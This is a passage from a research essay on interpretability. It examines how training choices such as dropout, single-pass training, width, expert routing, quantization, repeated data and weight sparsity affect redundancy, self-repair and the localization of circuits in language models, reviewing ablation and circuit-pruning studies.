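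Dropout affects whether a model with limited capacity should store a second copy of a fact. Suppose that knowing a fact lowers the loss by v, and that either of two copies is enough. At a dropout rate of 0.1, one copy is available 90% of the time and at least one of two is available 99% of the time, so the second copy lowers the expected loss by a further 0.09v. A model with no spare capacity should store that copy only if using the space for a new fact would lower the loss by less than 0.09v. Without dropout, the second copy doesn't lower the loss at all, so on this account capacity pressure now removes the spare copies that dropout once encouraged.

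*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) provides some indirect support. In image-recognition networks with a wide enough final layer, neurons split into groups that carried the same information with independent noise. This happened only when training was regularized and the training error had reached zero. A language model trained in a single pass through its data never reaches zero error, since much of the text is unpredictable, so by analogy it should have less of this redundancy.

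It is less clear how full frontier models are. Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on about 1,200 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 21. Token counts are a crude measure of how much a model has to store, because a lot of text repeats what it already knows, but the pressure to save space is presumably much weaker in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model. The pressure also varies within a model. Common patterns such as grammar are far more useful than an obscure date, so a model might keep spare copies of them after it has lost its spare copies of obscure facts.

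The argument also applies only to spare copies. In the voting example, nearly all of the hundred components contributing 0.05 each are needed to pass the threshold, so there is no particular reason to expect a model with no spare capacity to lose them. Capacity pressure should reduce overdetermination, backups and separate sufficient circuits (which are mathematically possible even with little overlap), but not necessarily the number of components that contribute.

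### Economy makes components shared

A full model can also save space through superposition, since features can share neurons. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, use a measure from earlier work on superposition to calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

fraction for feature i = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the vector for feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The fraction is 1 for a feature that overlaps with no other feature. In the small trained models, the fractions added up to roughly the number of dimensions, so the models left almost no space unused.

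Three features can be represented in two dimensions by vectors of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart. Each overlaps a little with the other two and scores 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, for a total of 2. If the two dimensions are two neurons and feature A lies along the first, features B and C each need both neurons. Removing the first neuron erases A and weakens B and C. Removing the second makes B and C indistinguishable. Both neurons are necessary, and each helps represent more than one feature.

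So economy makes removing a component more damaging without making the component easier to understand. An auditor who ablates one neuron would see a large effect, but on several behaviours at once.

Superposition also makes some redundancy useful in a model whose capacity is full. Features that share neurons interfere with one another, so each neuron is a noisy measure of any one feature. Averaging across several neurons reduces the noise if the interference differs between them. The extra components take up capacity, but they aren't spare, because removing them makes the model's answer worse.

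### Width can go either way

Theory supports opposite predictions for wider models, but the stronger mathematical results favor more diffuse causation. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Shevchenko and Mondelli, 2019) studies what happens when neurons are removed from networks trained in a single pass without dropout. For a two-layer network that keeps M neurons, the main term in the bound on the change in loss is proportional to √(log M / M), whatever the original width. Going from 100 remaining neurons to 10,000 lowers that term about sevenfold. Removing half the neurons should therefore change the loss less in a wider network.

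Each of the N neurons contributes 1/N of the output, and in a very wide network the neurons behave like independent draws from one distribution, so any large random sample gives about the same average. *Mean-field analysis for heavy ball methods* (2022) tested networks of 200 to 12,800 neurons per layer on handwritten digits and found that removing a random half of the neurons did steadily less damage as width increased. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports something similar for the final layer of wide image networks, where a random subset of neurons above a critical size performed like a full network of the same width as the subset.

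These results are about random removals, and in Shevchenko and Mondelli's theorem the remaining neurons are scaled up to compensate. An auditor usually removes the strongest components first and doesn't rescale the rest. The 1/N scaling also builds in much of the conclusion, because it makes each neuron's share of the output tiny from the start.

Superposition leads to the opposite prediction, that causation becomes more localized as models get wider. If a model has twenty features and six dimensions, some features have to share dimensions. With twenty dimensions, each feature could have its own, and a behaviour that depends on one feature could then depend on one unit. Which prediction holds probably depends on whether the wider model still has useful things to learn. If it does, the extra dimensions are more useful for storing new features than for copying existing ones.

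The largest open models now gain capacity mostly through extra experts, and neither prediction carries over directly to them. A copy in an expert that the router doesn't select contributes nothing. It could serve as a backup only if removing the selected expert made the router choose the expert holding the copy. More experts should at least reduce sharing, as they did in Chaudhari and colleagues' toy models.

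Theory predicts less about distillation. The student's loss depends only on its outputs, so two students with the same outputs but different internal arrangements have the same loss. The capacity pressure should be stronger in a student much smaller than its teacher, but this prediction doesn't apply when the two are the same size, as when DeepSeek merges its specialists.

### Rounding error

Because quantization rounds the weights, each component's contribution comes out slightly wrong. Suppose that n components each contribute T/n and that each contribution has an independent random error of relative size σ. Each error has a variance of σ²T²/n², and the n variances add up to σ²T²/n. Taking the square root and dividing by T gives the relative error of the sum:

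relative error = σ/√n

If σ is 5%, the error is 5% with one component and 0.5% with a hundred. Training that includes rounding could therefore favor spreading causation across many components.

If the contributions are unequal, the effective number of components replaces n, because the variance of the sum is σ²Σc². This is the dropout penalty with σ² in place of δ/(1 − δ). *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) shows that multiplying by Gaussian noise gives the same kind of penalty as dropout. The comparison also suggests that the effect is weak. An error of 5% is equivalent to a dropout rate of about 0.25%, and an error of 10% to a rate of about 1%, while GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 10%.

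The independence assumption often fails. Exact copies have the same weights and therefore the same rounding errors, so adding copies leaves the relative error at σ. Components that share a scaling factor also share any error in it, and components that read the same distorted residual stream pass on the same distortion. If the errors of any two components have correlation ρ, the relative error of the sum is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With σ at 5% and ρ at 0.1, a hundred components give an error of 1.65%, compared with 0.5% if their errors were independent, and adding more components cannot bring it below 1.58%.

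The assumption that errors are proportional to the contributions may matter even more, because without it rounding can make spreading a contribution less accurate. If a format uses one step size for a whole block of weights, a small weight can have as large an error as a big one. With a fixed error of s per component, the error of the sum of n components is s√n, so splitting one contribution among a hundred components makes the error ten times larger. Weights below half a step also round to zero.

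None of this applies to a model quantized after training, because its weights can no longer adapt. When training includes rounding, as at DeepSeek and Moonshot, any pressure would act mainly on the routed experts. But a given weight always rounds the same way under a fixed scale, so the optimizer may learn to compensate for the error without changing how many components contribute to a computation.

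### Predictions by trend

The table compares a model that has each trend with an otherwise similar model that lacks it. "No sign" means that no direction follows from the arguments above. Where a prediction depends on an unsettled condition, each possible case has its own row.

| Trend | Number of contributing components | A single component is necessary | Separate sufficient circuits | Sharing between behaviours |
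|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | fewer or unchanged | more likely or unchanged | fewer or unchanged | less or unchanged |
| Single pass, if the model is full | no sign | more likely | fewer | more |
| Greater width, if used for copies | more | less likely | more | no sign |
| Greater width, if used for dedicated units | fewer | more likely | no sign | less |
| More experts, few active | capped on each token | no sign | no sign | less |
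| Distillation into a smaller student | no sign | more likely | fewer | more |
| Distillation at equal size | no sign | no sign | no sign | no sign |
| Rounding in training, if errors are relative and independent | more | less likely | no sign | no sign |
| Rounding in training, if the error per component is fixed | fewer | more likely | no sign | no sign |

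## Experiments that change one thing in training

Theory doesn't settle the effect of most trends, and neither can comparing released models, because developers change many things from one model to the next. A cleaner test is to train two models that differ in a single setting. Researchers have done this for dropout, the number of nonzero weights and repeated data, but only on models far smaller than frontier models.

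### Dropout on and off

Liu and colleagues trained the same models with and without dropout, all for a single epoch. They trained BERT, which fills in masked words, on 10 billion tokens of web text at a dropout rate of 0 or 0.1. They also trained two sizes of Pythia, a family of research models that predict the next token, on a public text collection called The Pile. The 160-million-parameter model had a dropout rate of 0 or 0.3, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a rate of 0, 0.15 or 0.3. In a further condition, "early dropout", they switched dropout off after the first 35% of training.

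The models without dropout did better on every measure, and both families had lower loss. Given two sentences that differed in one point of grammar, Pythia more often assigned the higher probability to the grammatical one. BERT scored higher on a reading-comprehension test and marginally higher on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout, which earlier work had recommended to reduce underfitting, was also worse than no dropout. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a dropout rate of 0.15 was less harmful than 0.3 but still slowed learning.

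These scores explain why developers gave up dropout, but they can't show how many places in the network hold a given fact. The editing tests come closer to showing this. Liu and colleagues took subject-relation-object facts, each with many alternative wordings, and shuffled the objects within each relation, so that a city might end up in the wrong country. They then edited BERT to give the new, false answer and tested it on wordings that the edit had not used. An edit should carry over to every wording if the model stores the fact in one place, but if the model stores several copies, the edit may miss the copy that some wordings rely on.

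The experiment used two editing methods, MEND and ReFT. MEND trains a small extra network to convert an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a weight change that alters the target fact and leaves other answers unchanged. ReFT leaves the weights unchanged and adds a learned adjustment to the model's internal representation while it runs, here at four layers and only on the first and last tokens. After enough training, MEND succeeded more often on the BERT without dropout, a statistically clear difference across five random seeds, although the paper describes that model as only "slightly more editable". ReFT worked equally well with and without dropout.

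The MEND result fits Liu and colleagues' suspicion that dropout makes a model store several copies of a fact, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not count copies. They avoided causal tests, citing evidence that such tests depend heavily on the input and do not cleanly locate knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the BERT without dropout responded better to gradient-based editing because it was the better model, regardless of how it stored facts. The ReFT result is hard to count as evidence either way, since an adjustment made after the model has retrieved a fact could work equally well with one copy or five.

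The editing tests also covered only BERT, not the Pythia models, which are much closer in design to current language models. (The main text describes the BERT model as BERT-base, but an appendix describes it as the larger BERT-Large.)

In theory, removing dropout should leave the same number of separate sufficient circuits or fewer, and the MEND result leans towards fewer. Some redundancy can remain, since researchers have found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. A direct test would be to ablate components in each pair of models that Liu and colleagues released and compare how many removals it takes to destroy the same behaviour. This would take fairly little compute because the models are already trained. The Pythia models would be the better ones to test, because the formula for the dropout penalty implies that the pressure to spread is almost four times as strong at a dropout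 rate of 0.3 as at 0.1.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made a much more drastic change. They trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. A weight at zero could return if a later update made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

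Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels (individual numbers) of the residual stream vector. Spreading a concept across many channels would use up scarce connections, so training discourages it. A mixture-of-experts model is sparse in a different sense, in that most experts are unused on a given token but nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero.

Most of the models had eight layers and a width of 2,048, and they trained on Python code that other language models had written. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task was to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, to match the one that opened it.

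To find a circuit, they divided the model into nodes, which are smaller than most of the components discussed so far. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each node had an on/off switch, and switching it off fixed it at its average value. An optimizer adjusted all the switches together to minimize the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. The result was the smallest circuit the search could find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

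At the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's, averaged across tasks. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the network did not contain a second circuit that could take over. The test does not show whether any single node was necessary, because it removes the whole circuit at once.

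The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the point where the string ends.

Even these models contain some redundancy. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, two successive attention layers write nearly the same signal to the same residual channel. Zeroing the second layer's signal raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.004 nats per token, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The second layer therefore mostly amplifies the first, although zeroing alone would have made it look like an independent contributor.

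When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. This fits the prediction that extra width localizes behaviours if the model uses it for dedicated units, but a dense model has no such limit on its connections and could use the width for copies instead. Training on more tokens also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so longer training may not localize behaviours.

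Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run, which is far too much for frontier models. They are inefficient because their nonzero weights lie in irregular positions, while AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. One team member writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train special models is a downside of the approach, accepted because it makes the circuits so clean.

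The 16-fold difference is therefore weak evidence about whether causation in frontier models will grow more diffuse or more localized. But it suggests that simple tasks don't require diffuse causation, because a network can use much smaller circuits for them and still reach the same loss.

To connect the results to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that map the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and back. Training pushes the two models' computations to match at each layer, so that a run can start in one model and finish in the other. The researchers then shifted the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single, and used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test,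 on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the dense model's answer moved in the right direction but less steeply.

A shift in one channel of the sparse model becomes a shift along a direction in the dense model, which can involve many channels. The same feature can therefore be localized in the sparse model and spread over many units in the dense one. The bridge tests are preliminary and cover two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model.

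### Whether the small circuits are real

The size of a circuit is informative only if the model uses that circuit. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories and found reasons to doubt that the models use the circuits identified in them. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than the dense one, held for two of the three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less pronounced.

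Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she". If pruning can find a working circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, the circuit it finds for a real behaviour may not be the one the model uses.

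Some of the circuits for sensible tasks worked differently from the full model. One attention head attended from the last word to the name in the full model, but equally to every word in the pruned circuit. Equal attention worked only because the circuit's remaining nodes responded to almost nothing except names. Other nodes changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.

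The most telling test used a variant of the Mary-and-John task. In "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", which matches the first name. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. On prompts with two names of the same gender, this shortcut always gives the wrong answer. The full model gave the right answer 81% of the time. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only the shortcut.

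One cause may be the normalization step just before the model computes its logits, which can make a diffuse behaviour look localized. In the earlier example, a hundred components each contribute 0.05, for a total of 5. If pruning keeps ten of them, their total is only 0.5. But if pruning also shrinks everything else in the residual stream to a tenth of its size, normalization scales the whole stream back up tenfold, and the total returns to 5. The ten remaining components then appear to be a complete circuit. When Drori held the normalization factors at their original values, the circuits needed for a given loss became much larger. This did not fully solve the problem, because on the same-gender prompts it improved the circuits from one model and made those from another worse.

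Gao and colleagues' procedure could have a similar effect, because after pruning they rescale and shift the final logits to improve the circuit's score. They say it is unclear whether this is principled, and they acknowledge that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, in which the unused nodes take values from random text instead of staying at their average. However, these weaknesses apply to both dense and sparse models. If dense models are more diffuse, rescaling should shrink their apparent circuits more, so the true gap could be wider than 16-fold. Drori proposes testing this by repeating the comparison with a better pruning method.

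Drori may have made the problem worse by replacing the unused nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but now thinks that averages might have produced more faithful ones, though these would have needed about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Drori also says that the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on weight-sparse training itself.

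The replies under the post mostly accepted the criticism. One commenter, apparently from the original team, called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change their behaviour "very crisp", but had generally found that ablating nodes to their averages gave smaller circuits than ablating them to zero. Another had seen similar failures when pruning other kinds of networks, and explained that in a large network, a search can pick removals whose effects cancel out, and so produce almost any result with very few nodes. The proposed remedy is to have an adversary search for the combination of supposedly irrelevant nodes whose ablation does the most harm, and to accept the circuit only if it still works under that ablation.

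*Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes another model built for interpretability, requires a circuit to pass two tests. The circuit has to reproduce the full model's behaviour by itself, and performance has to collapse when the circuit is removed. In 14 of 15 examples, the circuits reached at least 95% on the first test with no more than 50 neurons (median 12). The second test would catch a circuit that the full model doesn't need, but not necessarily one that behaves differently on other prompts, as Drori's did.

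### Ablating one weight at a time

Instead of pruning the model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed a single weight from the intact model and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing where the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test the rule, the researchers switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied, and then did the reverse. A rule passes if the weight keeps at least 75% of its effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that covered everything would pass automatically.

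The tests covered Gao and colleagues' Python model, one of Drori's sparse models with a dense counterpart, and the smallest Pythia model. Each percentage is the share of nonzero weights with a rule that held on new text.

| Model | Weights | One sample of new text | Reliably across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model | sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
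| Drori's dense model | dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most rules refer to a single word or its immediate neighbours, so a weight that responds to a broader meaning would fail the test even if its role were simple.

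The size of the ablation effects is more relevant to localization than these percentages, because a weight can have a clear rule without being necessary to the model. Both sparse models had a substantial group of weights whose removal noticeably raised the loss, and about a quarter of these had reliable rules. The dense models had hardly any such weights. Measured by the largest single-ablation effect, the sparse models are therefore more localized at the level of individual weights. Part of the difference arises simply because a sparse model's computation is divided among fewer nonzero weights.

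Individual weights can also be more specific than their neurons. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some matter for one-digit numbers, some for two-digit and some for three-digit. An auditor who ablated the whole neuron would see only a general effect on numbers.

### Training repeatedly on the same data

Frontier developers are unlikely to adopt weight sparsity, but many may have to train on the same text several times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that each year web text grows by 3% while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens, repeating the tokens for as long as it helped. With standard settings, too many passes or too many parameters led to overfitting.

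They fixed this by increasing weight decay. The largest models did best with a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1, and eight passes over the data. Smaller models did best with 0.8 or 1.6 and 16 passes. With these settings, larger models were again consistently better than smaller ones.

In theory, such strong weight decay could make a model spread each step of a computation over more weights and still keep fewer backup circuits. Kim and colleagues used AdamW, and at a weight decay of 3.2 Xie and Li's cap on each weight falls to about 0.31, so at least four weights are needed to reach a sum of 1. But the cap holds strictly only under idealized training, and later layers can often make up for small weights by amplifying their output. A stronger penalty should also remove more of the duplicate circuits that run through several layers.

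In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found that heavy weight decay is not always needed. Min varied the batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each weight update. Small batches make the updates noisier, which seems to protect against overfitting. With 1 billion tokens, batches of about 64 sequences worked best, compared with 512 to 2,048 in published recipes for models of similar size. At that batch size, the best weight decay was 0.3 from the first pass to the last. Min then regrouped the documents into new sequences on every pass and applied weight decay to the token vectors, which the model also used to score its output. With these changes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 32 passes and the 153-million-parameter model for 240.

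Frontier developers probably couldn't follow this recipe in full. Min extrapolates, far beyond the measured range, that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 214 passes and more than 22 years. A developer with a deadline would use larger batches, for which Min found that tuning the weight decay was important. Strong weight decay therefore seems the more likely of the two methods to be used in frontier models. Training could again serve dropout's original purpose without dropout, since neither method relies on it.

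Chai and Xiong give a rough idea of how much repetition is worthwhile with ordinary settings. They estimate the number of passes at which a repeated token is worth, on average, half as much as a fresh one:

critical number of passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

The formula gives between five and six passes at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 21 tokens per parameter. This is a rough estimate, because the formula comes from models with at most 361 million parameters. Larger models also tolerate less repetition when the amount of text is fixed. With 1 billion tokens of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion.

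Training for several passes over the same data could bring back some of the redundancy that, according to the capacity argument, single-pass training should remove. Repeated passes need more regularization and lower the training error, which brings a language model closer to the conditions under which Doimo and colleagues found groups of near-copies. However, a developer would normally stop well before the training error reached zero, because predictions on new text would already be getting worse.

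Kim and colleagues' other method, ensembling, creates redundancy by design. They trained several models on the same data with different random seeds and averaged their logits. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than they estimated a single model of unlimited size would. Each network in an ensemble can do the task alone, so removing one usually changes little. To explain the benefit of ensembling, Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that many examples contain several features that would each give the right answer. According to the theory, a single model tends to learn only one of these features, and different members of an ensemble learn different ones.

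They then distilled an ensemble of eight models into a 300-million-parameter student by training it on the original data and text generated by the ensemble. The student kept 83% of the improvement. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right, it may have learned several features where an ordinary model learns one, and each could be enough to give the right answer. Distillation would then increase the number of sufficient circuits, whereas by the capacity argument, a student much smaller than its teacher should have fewer. Lower loss can't show that the student learned several features, because learning one better feature could also lower the loss.

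Even a student of the same size and design as its single teacher outperformed that teacher. The theory treats this as a hidden form of ensembling, in which the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start. DeepSeek's specialists share a base model and cover different subjects, so they are less likely than independently trained models to have learned different ways of doing the same thing.

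Developers may also repeat only their most valuable documents. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reserved 10% of the training tokens for repeated documents and varied how often each one appeared. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, about 155 for a model with 344 million parameters. At that count, the model was no better than one trained without repetition on two-thirds of the computing power. The most damaging count was higher for smaller models, at about 1,400 repeats for one with 34 million parameters.

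Chudnovsky and colleagues mention an earlier study by Hernandez and colleagues that linked the damage from repetition to weaker induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Repetition can therefore damage a specific mechanism as well as the overall score. The link does not show whether the copying behaviour moved to other components, spread over more of them or simply got worse.

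These four studies of repeated data compare loss and, in some cases, benchmark scores. None measures how many components carry a behaviour or whether any one component is necessary. It would be most informative to compare three models of the same size from Kim and colleagues: one trained with standard settings, one trained with strong weight decay, and one distilled from an ensemble. Ablating their components one at a time and then in groups would show whether the better models also have more backup components.

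## Removing components from models of different sizes

Researchers can also measure redundancy in existing models. They remove the same kind of component from small and large models in the same family and see how much the rest of the network compensates. A larger model is usually deeper as well as wider, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of width.

### Backup heads and the dropout explanation

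The first clear case of self-repair in a language model came from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model finds "Mary" in the Mary-and-John task and identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for this behavior. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

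When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest as backups. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. The rest behaved differently, such as by attending equally to both names.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 developed these backup heads because it was trained with dropout. If dropout were the only cause, backup heads should be rare in models trained without it.

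*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the same heads again and found a somewhat larger loss. Removing the name movers lowered the gap by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs so that they could not respond, the gap fell by another 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

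*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, removed one attention layer at a time, and compared each layer's direct and total effects on the answer's logit. The direct effect is the term the layer adds to the logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is removed and the rest of the network responds. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

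In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the leading answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was removed. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout. But McGrath and colleagues had no matching model with dropout, so they couldn't tell whether dropout increases self-repair. They also removed whole attention layers, so their results don't show how many heads did the repairing. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, and that this "natural dropout" favors robust networks as dropout does.

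### What self-repair consists of

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of layers and used ordinary text instead of chosen prompts. They defined the repair of a head as follows:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In models from several families, many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

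Some of this repair comes from the final normalization step. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and normalization then scales up every remaining contribution slightly. If it scales them up by 2%, a token's 10-logit lead over another token grows by 0.2 logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

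Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that oppose the head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron reacts to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The head looks 70% replaceable, although the model has no spare copy of it. On any one token, a few neurons often produced much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the strongest neuron made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

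Self-repair is therefore weak evidence of redundant causes, because rescaling and reduced opposition both weaken an ablation's effect without giving the model a second way to reach the answer. Ahmad and colleagues made this kind of objection to the GPT-2 backups.

Rushing and Nanda also describe how real backups could arise without dropout. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. An early component writes a signal that the job is needed, the first capable head does it, and that head's output suppresses the same activity in later heads. If a researcher removes the first head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. As evidence, they note that GPT-2's backup heads copy names in other text. The backups also start copying in the Mary-and-John task if researchers feed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

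On this account, a backup head does the same job elsewhere, so it isn't idle capacity. The account may not cover every component. Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, have no backups, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* found some compensation among them. In all eight models it tested outside GPT-2, supplementing an incomplete circuit with the induction heads its method selected worked better than supplementing it with random heads. In three of the eight, though, the method did no better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads.

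### Larger circuits, same algorithm

None of these studies examined how redundancy changes with model size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues came closer in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), where they searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the Mary-and-John task and subject-verb agreement. For each model, they estimated the importance of every connection, then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

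Larger models had larger circuits, counted in heads and MLP blocks. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for a task about years, 0.72 for the Mary-and-John task and for verb agreement, and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun. With only six model sizes, a correlation below about 0.81 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Larger models also have more heads (384 in Pythia-1.4B compared with 144 in Pythia-160M), so a circuit that took up the same share of every model would still be larger in the larger models.

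The steps of the computation changed much less with model size than the number of components did. Models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters solved the Mary-and-John task with largely the same types of head in the same order, although the smallest lacked one type. The particular heads performing a step could change during training. In Pythia-160M, one head stopped copying names after about 30 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, and other heads took its place while the model kept performing the task. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may have helped but did not test this. An auditor could therefore learn from a small model which steps to look for in a larger one, but would still have to find the heads that perform them.

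### The same damage does more harm in larger models

Gupta and colleagues measured how self-repair changes with model size in six Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They again used the Mary-and-John task and removed "retrieval heads", which attend to the right name and raise its logit. Removing ten heads takes away a larger contribution in some models than in others, so the main comparison matched the size of the lost contribution instead of the number of heads.

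Their accounting starts from the gap between the two names' logits and splits any damage to it into five terms:

H = D − R − B − N

- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution to the gap that the damaged heads no longer make.
- R, the release, is the change in the contribution of copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to give. It is positive when they lower it less.
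- B, the backup response, is the total change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks.
- N is the effect of the final normalization step, which the other terms leave out because they all use the original scale.
- H, the harm, is how much the gap actually shrinks.

The equation is true by definition because the gap equals the sum of all contributions plus a remainder. The gap therefore changes by −D + R + B + N, and the harm is that change with its sign reversed. The equation is useful because it shows where the repair came from.

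When the damage caused a deficit of 0.5 logits, the responses in the 410-million-parameter model added back about 0.55, leaving the gap slightly larger than before the damage. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a deficit of about 0.38 logits remained after the responses.

A second experiment used new prompts and a deficit of roughly 0.8 logits. The table splits the backup response into heads and MLP blocks. The last column counts the heads that supplied 90% of the helpful part of the response.

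| Parameters | Deficit (D) | Release (R) | Other heads (part of B) | MLP blocks (part of B) | Normalization (N) | Harm (H) | Harm as share of deficit | Responding heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −8% | 9 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −28% | 1 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −4% | 14 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 54% | 19 |
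| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 68% | 32 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 68% | 34 |

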